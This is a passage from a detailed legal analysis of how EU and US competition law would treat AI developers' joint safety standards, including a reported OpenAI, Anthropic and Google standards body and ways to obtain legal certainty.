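- A public health agency or university could estimate how much such a fall would reduce the risk of an attack. The Commission regards reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations as particularly valuable evidence of benefits to society.

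The number of tests completed would prove little, and benefits to the developers themselves, such as cheaper insurance, would not count.

The contract also has a gap, because the five have promised only to run the test, and testing a model protects nobody unless someone acts on the result. They could promise to publish the results so that customers and regulators could respond. A promise to fix every serious weakness before release would bring a larger gain, but it would be a heavier restriction and need its own justification.

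The last step in the evidence, from weaknesses fixed to attacks prevented, is the least certain. Nobody can count the epidemics that a test has prevented, and estimates for such rare events vary widely. In *European Superleague* the Court of Justice of the European Union required "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains", even if the rules have laudable aims. The Commission is a little more flexible about benefits to society. If there are no data to calculate a benefit, it may accept other evidence that customers gain a clearly identifiable and more than marginal benefit (paragraph 589). The five would do best to measure how often the test finds a weakness and how well the fix works, and to give a range for what they cannot measure.

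### Do the five need a binding rule?

Indispensability is the hardest requirement for the five to meet, because the Commission starts from the position that binding standards are not indispensable. An authority would look for a realistic alternative that achieves the same gain with less harm to competition. An obvious candidate is a voluntary test whose results the developers publish.

The strongest reply is that a voluntary test would not last, because each developer gains by skipping it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US antitrust policy, Felstead (2025) warns that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety. Felstead quotes Askell and colleagues, who describe this race as a collective action problem in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting.

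An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer that skips the test saves €1 million, launches two weeks early and takes €5 million in sales from each rival that tests. Suppose also that each untested model costs every developer €2 million in expected losses, because an attack would damage the whole industry. The table shows one developer's gain or loss per release, in millions of euros, compared with its result if all five test.

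| | The other four test | The other four skip |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 0 | −28 |
| It skips | +19 | −9 |

The developer is €19 million better off skipping the test, whatever the others do. But if all five skip it, each loses €9 million. A contract with a penalty above €19 million would solve the problem if the courts would enforce it.

The Commission accepts this kind of reasoning for sustainability agreements. Under paragraph 566, an agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase" to stop competitors from free-riding on a company that invests first. The five could strengthen their case by limiting the duty to two years and then checking whether they still need it.

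However, the reply depends on facts that the five developers would have to prove. If customers' reaction to a skipped test would cost a developer more than €19 million, publishing the results would be enough. The developers' own safety frameworks also weaken their case somewhat, because the frameworks suggest that companies will test without a contract. Internal records of a developer shortening its tests to keep up with a rival would be much better evidence than a theory about incentives.

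Existing law weakens the argument further. Felstead notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires evaluation, risk mitigation and reporting from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, companies do not need a restrictive agreement to make each other obey a law that already binds them. An agreement may still be indispensable if it sets a substantially higher standard than the law, or achieves the law's goal faster or more cheaply. The five would have to show what their test adds to the evaluations they must already carry out.

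The most useful precedent is an agreement on washing machines. In 2000 the Commission allowed producers and importers to agree to stop making or importing machines with high energy consumption, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000). The agreement covered virtually all European manufacturers and importers, according to a summary on the legal database vLex, so a binding rule for almost a whole industry can qualify for the exception.

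In a similar, hypothetical example in the Guidelines, all the producers agree to phase out models that make up about 35% of sales, which raises the price for the average buyer of those models by at least €40 to €70. The producers had first tried advertising campaigns, but studies showed that these failed because many buyers found it difficult to weigh future savings on electricity and water against a higher price today. The Commission concludes that a milder measure would not have worked and that the agreement probably qualifies.

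The five could follow the same order by first running the test voluntarily for a year, publishing who used it, and recording whether anyone skipped it and why. They would not need the contract if all five kept testing, but if two stopped when a rival launched early, they would have evidence that they needed it.

### When the people protected are not customers

Consumers must also receive a fair share of the gains. Here, "consumers" means the companies' direct and indirect customers, including businesses. The benefits to them must at least make up for the harm the restriction causes them.

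This fits AI safety badly, because the customers of the five face higher prices and later releases as a result of the test, while most of the people it protects may never use these models. Paragraph 485 presumes that consumers benefit from standards that make products compatible, but not from safety standards. It also gives weight to procedures that protect users' interests, so the five could help their case a little by giving customers a role in writing the test.

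The Commission recognises three kinds of benefit in its chapter on sustainability. The first comes from using the product, for example when vegetables taste better. A test for biological weapons gives customers little benefit of this kind.

Customers may also value a product because it does less harm to others, for instance when they pay more for wood from sustainable forests. The five could survey their customers on how much extra they would pay for a tested model. People often overstate their generosity in surveys, so the questions need realistic context. The Commission also warns companies against projecting their own preferences onto consumers, which developers with strong views on AI risk could easily do.

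Collective benefits are the most promising kind. They reach a wider part of society, whether or not customers care about them. Under paragraph 587, the companies must describe the benefits, provide evidence for them, identify who receives them, and show that their customers substantially overlap with that group or are part of it. They must also show that the customers' share of the benefits outweighs the harm to those customers. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so that benefit can count. But few people who buy cotton clothes will benefit if growing the cotton sustainably saves water in a distant region.

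An engineered epidemic resembles air pollution because it could reach almost anyone, including the customers of the five. An attack on a power grid outside the EU would be more like the cotton example. The Commission says a substantial overlap is less likely when benefits are spread across a large section of society, but this should not matter much if nearly all the customers face the risk themselves.

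Even then, most of the benefit may not count. Suppose the test reduces expected losses by €2 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people, or €900 million in total. If 150 million of them are customers, only their €300 million counts. The standard would pass if it cost each customer €1 a year but fail if it cost €3, although the total cost of €450 million would be only half the benefit to the EU as a whole.

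The five may also be unable to rely on collective benefits at all, since AI safety may not count as sustainability. They could argue that the principle is older than the 2023 chapter. In the washing machine case of 2000, the Commission counted lower emissions from power stations among the benefits to consumers. The chapter also builds on a general rule that benefits in a related market can count if substantially the same consumers receive them. This is a good argument, but the Commission admits it has little experience of measuring collective benefits.

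### Would enough competition remain?

The agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The Court treats a large combined market share as one possible sign that it would. But for sustainability agreements, the European Commission accepts that even a whole industry can take part if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price.

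The five companies would probably pass this condition. They could still compete on price, speed and what their models can do, and they could advertise extra safety tests. But if the common test became a de facto standard and outsiders could not get access to it (paragraph 486), the five could fail this condition even with good evidence on the other three.

### Rules that serve a legitimate aim

The Court has also held that some restrictive rules fall outside Article 101(1) altogether and do not need the exception. This separate route is named after two judgments, *Wouters* (2002) and *Meca-Medina* (2006). *Wouters* concerned a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. In *Meca-Medina*, the Court accepted the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules, including a limit on the steroid nandrolone. The rules restricted athletes' freedom but protected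 their health and fair competition in sport.

In *European Superleague*, the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised what an association must show to use this route:

1. Its rules pursue a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not in itself anti-competitive.
2. The means it has chosen are genuinely necessary for that objective.
3. Any resulting restriction of competition goes no further than necessary and, in particular, does not eliminate all competition.

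The Court described the tests of Article 101(3) as more stringent than these conditions. The conditions would appeal to a safety body because they refer to the public interest and do not require customers to receive a fair share of the benefit. Protecting people who have never used an AI model could therefore count in full. A limit on how much help a model may give with biological weapons somewhat resembles the anti-doping limit on nandrolone.

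*European Superleague* narrowed the route. FIFA and UEFA, which govern football worldwide and in Europe, required their prior approval for any new international club competition and could punish clubs and players that took part without it. Both also earned money from their own competitions, so they were deciding whether their rivals could enter the market. The Court accepted that football may need common rules and even prior approval, but it held that such powers restrict competition by object if no transparent, objective, precise, non-discriminatory and proportionate rules govern their use.

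The Court then held that *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* do not apply to restrictions by object, whatever legitimate aim the association has. It said the same in a judgment on the International Skating Union (Chillin'Competition, *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)*, 2024). Courts must therefore first decide whether a rule restricts competition by object, and may consider the *Wouters* route only if it does not (Wolters Kluwer, *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*). A restriction by object can be justified only under Article 101(3).

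An industry safety body might be able to use what remains of this route. The Court says the route applies "in particular" to professional and sporting associations that pursue ethical or principled objectives, which does not rule out an association of AI developers. The Commission also cites both judgments in its chapter on sustainability agreements, so it does not seem to confine them to lawyers and athletes. But developers who set rules for a market in which they compete have a more obvious conflict of interest than a bar association, and a court might hesitate to give them the same latitude.

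If the five adopted their duty to test as a rule of an association, they would have an arguable case under *Wouters*. Preventing biological attacks is a legitimate aim, and the rule would leave each developer to decide when to release its models. They would still have to show that a binding rule was necessary, which would take much the same evidence as proving indispensability. It would be sensible to prepare a case under Article 101(3) and use *Wouters* as a second line of argument.

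The argument would be much weaker for an association that could decide which models its members' rivals may release, for example because cloud providers had agreed to serve only approved developers. The association would at least need published criteria, deadlines for decisions and proportionate penalties before it used that power. Under *European Superleague*, identical requirements would also be discriminatory if outsiders could not meet them in practice, such as a test that only a developer with its own virology laboratory could run.

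## Would the standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meet the conditions?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to set up a joint standards body for frontier AI. They have not published its rules, but press reports give enough detail to show which of the four conditions in paragraph 451 of the Horizontal Guidelines the body would struggle to meet.

### What is known about the body

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for a US standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release (Deutscher 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing the idea before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic,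 OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Most of the other details come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

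The fullest summary of the plan is by 李 (Li), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site. SAFA would:

- support testing by outsiders before developers release a model;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors;
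- set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation.

SAFA might also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some of the working group doubt it has the resources to do all of it. The sources do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, although SAFA's standards could apply to their models later.

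The government's role so far is informal. Li reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. Former officials such as Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, are under discussion for senior posts, but hiring them would not make SAFA a public authority.

SAFA is separate from the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a White House agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September and that covers independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards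 and board reviews. SAFA could gain influence from this agreement if the companies hire only auditors that SAFA considers qualified, but neither report describes such a link.

Promises to a government usually fall outside Article 101, but an authority could find an agreement between rivals if the companies check on each other and each complies because the others do. Donald Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Article 101 also covers gentleman's agreements, so it would not matter that the promises bind only morally.

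As of 6 December 2026, the three companies had published no charter for SAFA. Its legal form, seat, membership rules, voting system, fees and penalties were unknown, and there was no report that it had launched. Of these, legal form matters least for competition law, because a non-profit company and a loose association can both adopt decisions that Article 101 covers.

### What FINRA has that the new body would lack

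FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but its power comes from a US statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. With narrow exceptions, the Act requires any firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, which for ordinary brokers is FINRA. A broker that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore generally cannot leave and keep trading for the public.

FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or expel it. For most brokers, expulsion means the end of the business.

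The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, and most need the SEC's approval before they take effect. The SEC can also change existing rules. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Act also requires FINRA's rules to give members fair representation in choosing directors, provide a fair disciplinary procedure, and place no unnecessary burden on competition.

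No law would require developers to join SAFA, and it could punish members only under its contracts with them. No public agency would approve its rules or hear appeals. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, argued that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI would depend on its design. For EU competition law, the most important design choice is leaving out the public supervisor that FINRA has.

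*Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar case, explains why. The Court of Justice distinguished two ways a Member State can let a profession regulate itself. If the state defines the public-interest criteria and essential principles that the rules must follow, and keeps the power to make the final decision, the rules remain state measures and Article 101 does not apply. Otherwise the association alone is responsible for the rules, and Article 101 applies. The Dutch bar fell into the second group even though it had statutory backing. SAFA has no such backing, so its position would be weaker.

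A US statute might not be enough either. *Wouters* concerned powers granted by a Member State, and it is unclear how far its reasoning would protect rules made under the law of a non-EU country. In its first *Wood Pulp* judgment (1988), the Court rejected American exporters' reliance on a US law that allowed export cartels, because the law did not require anyone to form one. Encouragement from the White House is an even weaker defence than a law of that kind.

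### The four conditions applied to SAFA

It is unclear who will be able to join SAFA's drafting groups and vote. If only the founders can, SAFA will fail the first condition. It has three known founders, and Li reports that they have not settled the membership rules. Some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will find it hard to take part in writing the standards. Being left out of the first evaluations does not necessarily exclude a developer from the drafting, and may even save it money.

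The founders have a conflict of interest over the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Suppose SAFA requires tests for every model that is more capable than the best models of 2026. A rival that reaches this level in 2028 would have to pay for tests that the founders did not have to pass when they reached it. The rule may still be sensible, because experts may understand the risks better by then. But SAFA would need a technical reason for the threshold, and the rival should be able to question that reason before SAFA adopts the threshold.

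Open-source developers could also point out problems that the founders may overlook. Many of them publish their models' weights, so customers can run the models on their own computers. The developers then cannot monitor users' requests for signs of misuse, as a company can when it runs its model in its own data centres. A standard that required such monitoring would exclude these models, even if it did not mention them. SAFA might have an objective reason to require monitoring if no other safeguard gave equal protection, but it should hear from the developers concerned before it decides.

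SAFA could meet the first condition by letting every company in an affected market, including evaluators, join and vote on equal terms. This rule should apply from the first technical draft, because the condition also covers preparatory work. The founders can discuss who should be chief executive alone, because that discussion does not set a standard.

SAFA has not adopted any standards, so it is too early to judge whether it meets the transparency condition. The start is not encouraging, since outsiders have learned about the plan mainly from leaks. But this is the easiest condition to meet. SAFA could do so by publishing a work programme, releasing drafts for comment and giving reasons for its responses. It is not known whether the founders will arrive with finished texts, but they could draw on their own safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum's briefs, among other material. SAFA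 should therefore disclose which existing documents it is using and allow participants to replace the main choices in them.

The third condition is the hardest to meet if SAFA follows FINRA closely. Stan reports that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and according to Li, the founders want it to be better able to act than the Forum. Whether SAFA meets the condition depends on what happens to a member that releases a model without the required test. It probably does if the member only loses a certificate for that model, but it does not if the member has to pay a fine.

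The plan to build on existing commitments carries a less obvious risk. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company promised to set its own risk thresholds. If SAFA replaces these with a common threshold that members must apply, each company would owe its rivals a duty to apply it, instead of being free to fulfil its promise in its own way. SAFA could avoid this by stating in its charter that members may sell models that do not comply with its standards and may always do more than the standards require.

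SAFA could put the text of the standards online at almost no cost, so access to it is unlikely to be a problem, but access to testing may be. If customers came to expect a SAFA evaluation, developers left out of the first round would have a complaint, because they could not get the evidence their competitors were showing customers. The price of a test, the rules for non-members and how SAFA would choose auditors are not known. SAFA should let any developer ask for an evaluation, charge no more than the evaluation costs, and approve every auditor that meets published criteria.

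The body's funding could affect both participation and access. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that it would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and enough computing power. Industry funding is compatible with the four conditions. But if each company's votes depended on how much it paid, the founders would control the standards, and if large contributors could have their models tested first, access would no longer be equal.

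### Two hypothetical charters

The founders could build very different bodies from the same plan. Both of the charters below are invented.

| Clause | Charter A: open body | Charter B: founders' body |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on standards | Any company in an affected market can join and vote | The three founders decide, and other members may comment |
| Drafts | Public, with written replies to comments | For members only |
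| Text of the standard | Free | Free |
| Duty to comply | None | Members must pass every required test before release |
| Penalty | A failed model does not get the mark | A fine of up to 2% of annual revenue |
| Evaluators | Any that meets published criteria | Two, which the founders license, and no other results count |

A body under Charter A would very probably satisfy paragraph 451, even if every large developer used its standards. It would still have to prevent members from discussing release dates in meetings, and its evaluators would have to treat outsiders fairly. A competition authority could re-examine the body if members secretly agreed to make the standards compulsory.

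Charter B fails the first condition because only the founders can vote, the second because outsiders cannot follow the work, and the third because members must comply. It may also fail the fourth, because the standard's text, though free, would be of little use to a developer that could not get a test from one of the two evaluators.

Charter B could fail the conditions and still be lawful, but the founders would then have to defend each restrictive clause in an individual assessment. Reasons that might justify one clause may not justify another.

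The clause giving the founders control is the hardest to justify, because the safety benefits do not depend on it. A body can bind its members to a strict test and still let every member vote on what the test contains. A wish for speed might justify a small drafting team or a temporary restriction, but Charter B gives the founders control permanently.

*The duty to pass.* To justify this duty, the founders would need evidence that developers skip voluntary tests under competitive pressure. The duty to pass is also heavier than a duty to run a test and report the result, because a member that fails cannot release its model. The body could therefore keep a product off the market, and the founders who run it sell competing products. Under *European Superleague*, such a power may be a restriction by object unless clear and fair rules limit it. Charter B might meet that standard with published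 pass marks, deadlines and an appeal to people who do not work for a competitor. The founders would have much less to justify if they required members only to publish their results.

A fine has to remove the gain from skipping a test, but it should not be much larger than the gain. In the earlier example of five developers, the gain was €19 million per release. Under Charter B, a member with annual revenue of €10 billion could be fined €200 million, more than ten times that gain. The founders would do better to tie the maximum fine to the likely gain and let an independent panel decide on fines, so that no company could fine a rival.

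The fines might also be impossible to collect. If the duty to pass is void under Article 101(2), a court would not enforce a penalty for breaching it. A FINRA member cannot escape a fine this way, because FINRA's power to impose it comes from a statute.

The risk of leaked test questions might justify having only a few evaluators, here two, for a limited period, but not letting the founders choose them. An evaluator that depends on the founders for its licence has a reason to please them, and it also sees their rivals' unreleased models. An independent selection panel would reduce the first problem. To keep details of rivals' models from the founders, the evaluators could give the body only a pass or fail and send the full results to the model's developer.

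Together the clauses would do more harm than each would alone. A small developer that joined would have to follow rules it could not vote on, pass tests run by evaluators its rivals had licensed, and pay a fine if it released a model without those tests. If it stayed out, it would avoid the fines, but test results from other evaluators would not count. Customers might then force it to join on the founders' terms or lose sales.

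Giving the body a small budget would not limit the founders' financial risk. Under Regulation 1/2003, when an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, the maximum fine is 10% of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market. If the association cannot pay, it must ask its members to cover the fine.

### Does a safety body need powers?

A voluntary body may achieve little. Li quotes someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that founding such organisations does not necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and politicians sometimes create them to respond to public concern. A body that can punish its members is harder to dismiss as a gesture, and a developer will find it easier to delay a release if it knows its rivals face the same rule.

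The founders could make this argument under Article 101, but only if they can support it with evidence. The safest approach is to adopt something like Charter A first and add a narrow duty only if companies skip the voluntary tests. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the founders can ask legislators to make the tests compulsory. A law would also cover developers that never join the body, which neither charter can do.

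Some supporters mainly want to keep politicians out. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. There are good reasons to fear political control, but independence from the government makes Article 101 more likely to apply to the body, because the companies are then making the rules themselves. Independence from the companies is more useful in a competition case. If experts with no stake in any developer wrote the tests and decided who had passed, it would be harder to argue that the founders had designed the tests to hold back rivals.

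Critics fear that the largest companies will write rules that keep other companies small. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who will write them, who may take part and who stands to benefit. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

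The three companies' announced plan to write safety standards is not a cartel in the usual competition-law sense, which is an agreement between rivals on matters such as prices or output. But the first condition does cover Gomez's question about who may participate. Cohere competes with the founders for business customers, so under paragraph 452 it should be able to help draft any standard that affects that market. If SAFA refused, Cohere would have a much stronger case than it has now.

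Even if Cohere took part, the majority could still adopt rules it disliked, including a test that is expensive for a smaller company. The test would need to have a real safety purpose, go no further than that purpose required, and be open to everyone on fair terms. Competition law gives rivals a fair chance to meet a standard but does not guarantee that they will.

Other critics, including Bill Gates, say self-regulation is not enough for AI. Article 101 does little to address that concern, because a voluntary standard can meet all four conditions and still require very little of developers.

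## How can developers obtain legal certainty, and do they need an exemption?

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption, as the X/Open computer makers did. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system, so developers who write a safety standard now have to judge its legality themselves. If they want more certainty, they can ask the Commission for an informal letter. The Commission can also accept commitments or formally find that Article 101 does not apply, but companies cannot simply request either. In the US, AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law.

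### Self-assessment

A developer can assess an agreement without anyone's permission. The assessment should record who could join the drafting, what share of the market the participants hold, and which less restrictive rules they considered. This assessment will usually be enough for a voluntary standard that meets all four conditions in paragraph 451 of the Horizontal Guidelines.

However, even careful legal advice does not protect a company from a fine if the advice turns out to be wrong, as the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013), a case about Austrian freight forwarders. A national authority's decision in the company's favour does not protect it either.

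An assessment can also go out of date. A test that three small developers use in its first year may cover most of the market by its third, and a duty to comply with it that did little harm at first could then restrict competition. Developers should repeat the assessment when membership grows or large customers begin to insist on the standard.

### A guidance letter from the Commission

The Commission's 2022 notice on informal guidance lets companies ask how Article 101 applies to a particular agreement. The Commission may answer if three conditions are met:

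- The agreement raises a new or unresolved question that the existing law and guidance do not answer clearly enough.
- An answer would be useful beyond the applicants, for example because the practice is spreading or serves an EU priority.
- The Commission can answer from the facts supplied, without an investigation of its own.

The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions, but it can consider a plan that is sufficiently advanced. It will not normally answer if the same question is before the EU courts, or if an authority or court in the EU is already dealing with the agreement. It may also decline a request that qualifies.

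In July 2025 the Commission issued two such letters. One concerned port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together, and the other concerned a group of carmakers and suppliers that wanted to negotiate licences for standard-essential patents jointly. The port letter is closer to a safety standard, because joint buyers have to agree at least roughly on what the equipment should do. But a specification for equipment that companies buy is different from a rule about the products they sell, and a developer could not treat either letter as approval of a common AI test.

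No AI developer or safety body appears to have announced a request of its own. One may have asked privately, since companies do not have to publicise their requests.

The five developers in the earlier example, who bind themselves to run a common test for biological weapons risk, would have a good case for a letter. It is unsettled whether AI safety counts as sustainability under the Guidelines, and the answer would matter to every consortium that wants a binding minimum. The five would need to submit a draft contract, their market shares, their evidence that voluntary testing fails and their own legal analysis. Merely asking whether "safety cooperation" is lawful would be too vague.

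A favourable letter would greatly reduce the risk of a fine. The Commission will in principle not fine applicants for relying on it in good faith, provided the facts they gave were accurate and have not changed materially. But the letter does not bind national authorities or courts. If one of the five abandoned the test, a court could still hold that the duty to run it was void.

Asking the Commission for guidance also has drawbacks. The Commission publishes its letters, with business secrets removed, and may use what the applicants told it in a later investigation. Developers that still disagree about the contract may not want to show it to a regulator. The notice sets no firm deadline for a reply, which is awkward in an industry that releases new models every few months.

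### Commitments and findings of inapplicability

The Commission can accept commitments under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 only when it intends to order companies to end an infringement, so a consortium cannot use them to get its charter approved in advance. The ship classification societies used commitments after the Commission had objected to how they treated outsiders.

A commitment decision closes the Commission's case without declaring the agreement lawful. In *Gasorba* (2017), about supply contracts for Spanish petrol stations, the Court of Justice held that a national court may still examine agreements covered by commitments and find them void. The Commission can fine a company that breaks its commitments up to 10% of its turnover without proving the original infringement. An AI consortium can use commitments to end a case and keep its standard in use, but they are a poor substitute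 for drafting the standard openly from the start.

Article 10 would give much stronger protection. It allows the Commission to formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four tests of Article 101(3). National courts and authorities may not contradict such a decision, so with one, the five developers could enforce their contract with far more confidence.

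An Article 10 decision is hard to get because the Commission acts only on its own initiative and where the EU's public interest requires it. The regulation's preamble reserves this power for exceptional cases, particularly new types of agreement that the case law has not settled. In the regulation's first 20 years, the Commission never used it. An agreement on a binding AI safety test would fit the description of a new type of agreement well, and a consortium could suggest a decision, but it would be unwise to delay its work in the hope of one.

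A 1971 Council regulation, No 2821/71, also empowers the Commission to issue block exemptions, which cover whole categories of agreements, for research and development, specialisation, and "the application of standards or types". The Commission has issued them for the first two but not for standards. To do so, it would need enough experience of individual cases to say which agreements can be expected to meet the tests of Article 101(3), and it has no such experience with AI safety standards. Issuing a few guidance letters would be a sensible way to start building it.

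### The United Kingdom

Developers that sell in the UK need a separate assessment, because the Commission's letters carry no legal force there. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the UK's equivalent of Article 101, published guidance on horizontal agreements in August 2023. Its four conditions for standards are essentially the same as the EU's, so a consortium that meets paragraph 451 should have little extra to do. The guidance has no section on AI safety. The CMA also invites companies to discuss planned environmental sustainability agreements with it, and says it will not normally fine them if it raised no concerns. An AI consortium could still approach the CMA, but without the same assurance about fines.

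### What the companies have asked for in the US

The public campaign for an exemption began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, so the step needs no permission from competition authorities. The third step is coordination between governments.

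The legal difficulty is in the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Although this step includes standards, Amodei's legal warning is about pacing. He writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to mediate safety talks between competitors or narrowly permit them. Permission for talks would let rivals discuss a standard, but it would not necessarily cover a contract that obliges them to follow it.

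Other requests went further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would be aimed at limits on development, so a consortium that only wanted a common test would benefit incidentally, if at all.

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The wording of such a clause would determine how much it helps standards bodies. If it protected only warnings about threats, members could tell each other about a new attack but would still have to justify a joint rule on how to test for it.

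In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If the law itself imposed the duty, developers would not need an exemption.

### The case that uncertainty deters cooperation

The fullest argument for changing US law comes from Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk. In a 2025 paper on cooperation between AI labs, Felstead lists standard-setting among the useful forms of collaboration, along with joint testing, incident sharing and shared computing power. Open technical standards would raise the minimum level of safety and make models easier to compare and audit.

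Felstead's main point is that even if most safety agreements would survive in court, companies may never attempt them. A cautious legal department may advise against an agreement because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing whatever its result. The US antitrust agencies once acknowledged this problem, writing that a perception of hostility to agreements between competitors "may deter the development of procompetitive collaborations". Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can collaborate on safety standards.

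The strength of the argument varies with the type of agreement. US courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price-fixing, and assess most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies this to four versions of a coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

- If each company decides independently to pause when its model fails a danger test, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
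- If companies sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as an agreement to limit output and condemn it automatically.
- If each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails, the effect may be much the same, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that comply do not break antitrust law.

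In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead returned to the subject after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

Standards are in a better position because a US statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to standards bodies for their standards work, as Felstead notes in the 2025 paper. The statute defines a standards body by its procedures, which must include openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. These requirements overlap heavily with the EU's first two conditions, and a body that let only its founders vote would struggle to qualify under either system. The definition excludes the companies that take part in the body, so a developer cannot assume that the body's protection covers its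 own conduct.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out four possible reforms. They would be of very different use to a group that writes standards:

| Reform | Starting point in US law | Likely use for a standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Let the joint-research statute cover some limits on output, if they are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger | The statute excludes agreements that restrict output | Small, unless the standard can stop a release |
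| Exempt the exchange of information about AI risks | A 2015 law exempts sharing information about cyber threats | Helps drafters share evidence, but does not cover the rules they adopt |
| Issue new agency guidelines with safe harbours for safety research | The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 | Moderate, if the guidelines also deal with standards |
| Encourage labs to request a "business review" | The Justice Department can already give its view of a specific plan | Large, because a body can submit its draft charter |

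Felstead presents these as starting points for discussion and does not want to free AI labs from antitrust scrutiny altogether. Only the first two would need Congress to act.

### The replies

Three days after Amodei's essay, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, reacted by saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Regulation can keep new companies out, and an exemption would let the existing ones coordinate. The Trump administration makes the same accusation when it calls this "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, although they accept the need for safety talks and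 propose a way to structure them.

This is a serious objection to the combination of requests, but it has less bearing on guidance. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the agencies' collaboration guidelines in 2024, and Felstead thinks the FTC may be interested in issuing new ones. The vote does not show what Ferguson would put in guidance on AI.

The EU's top competition enforcer said in September 2026 that competition between AI companies mitigates risk, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The enforcer also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior US official said at the time that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

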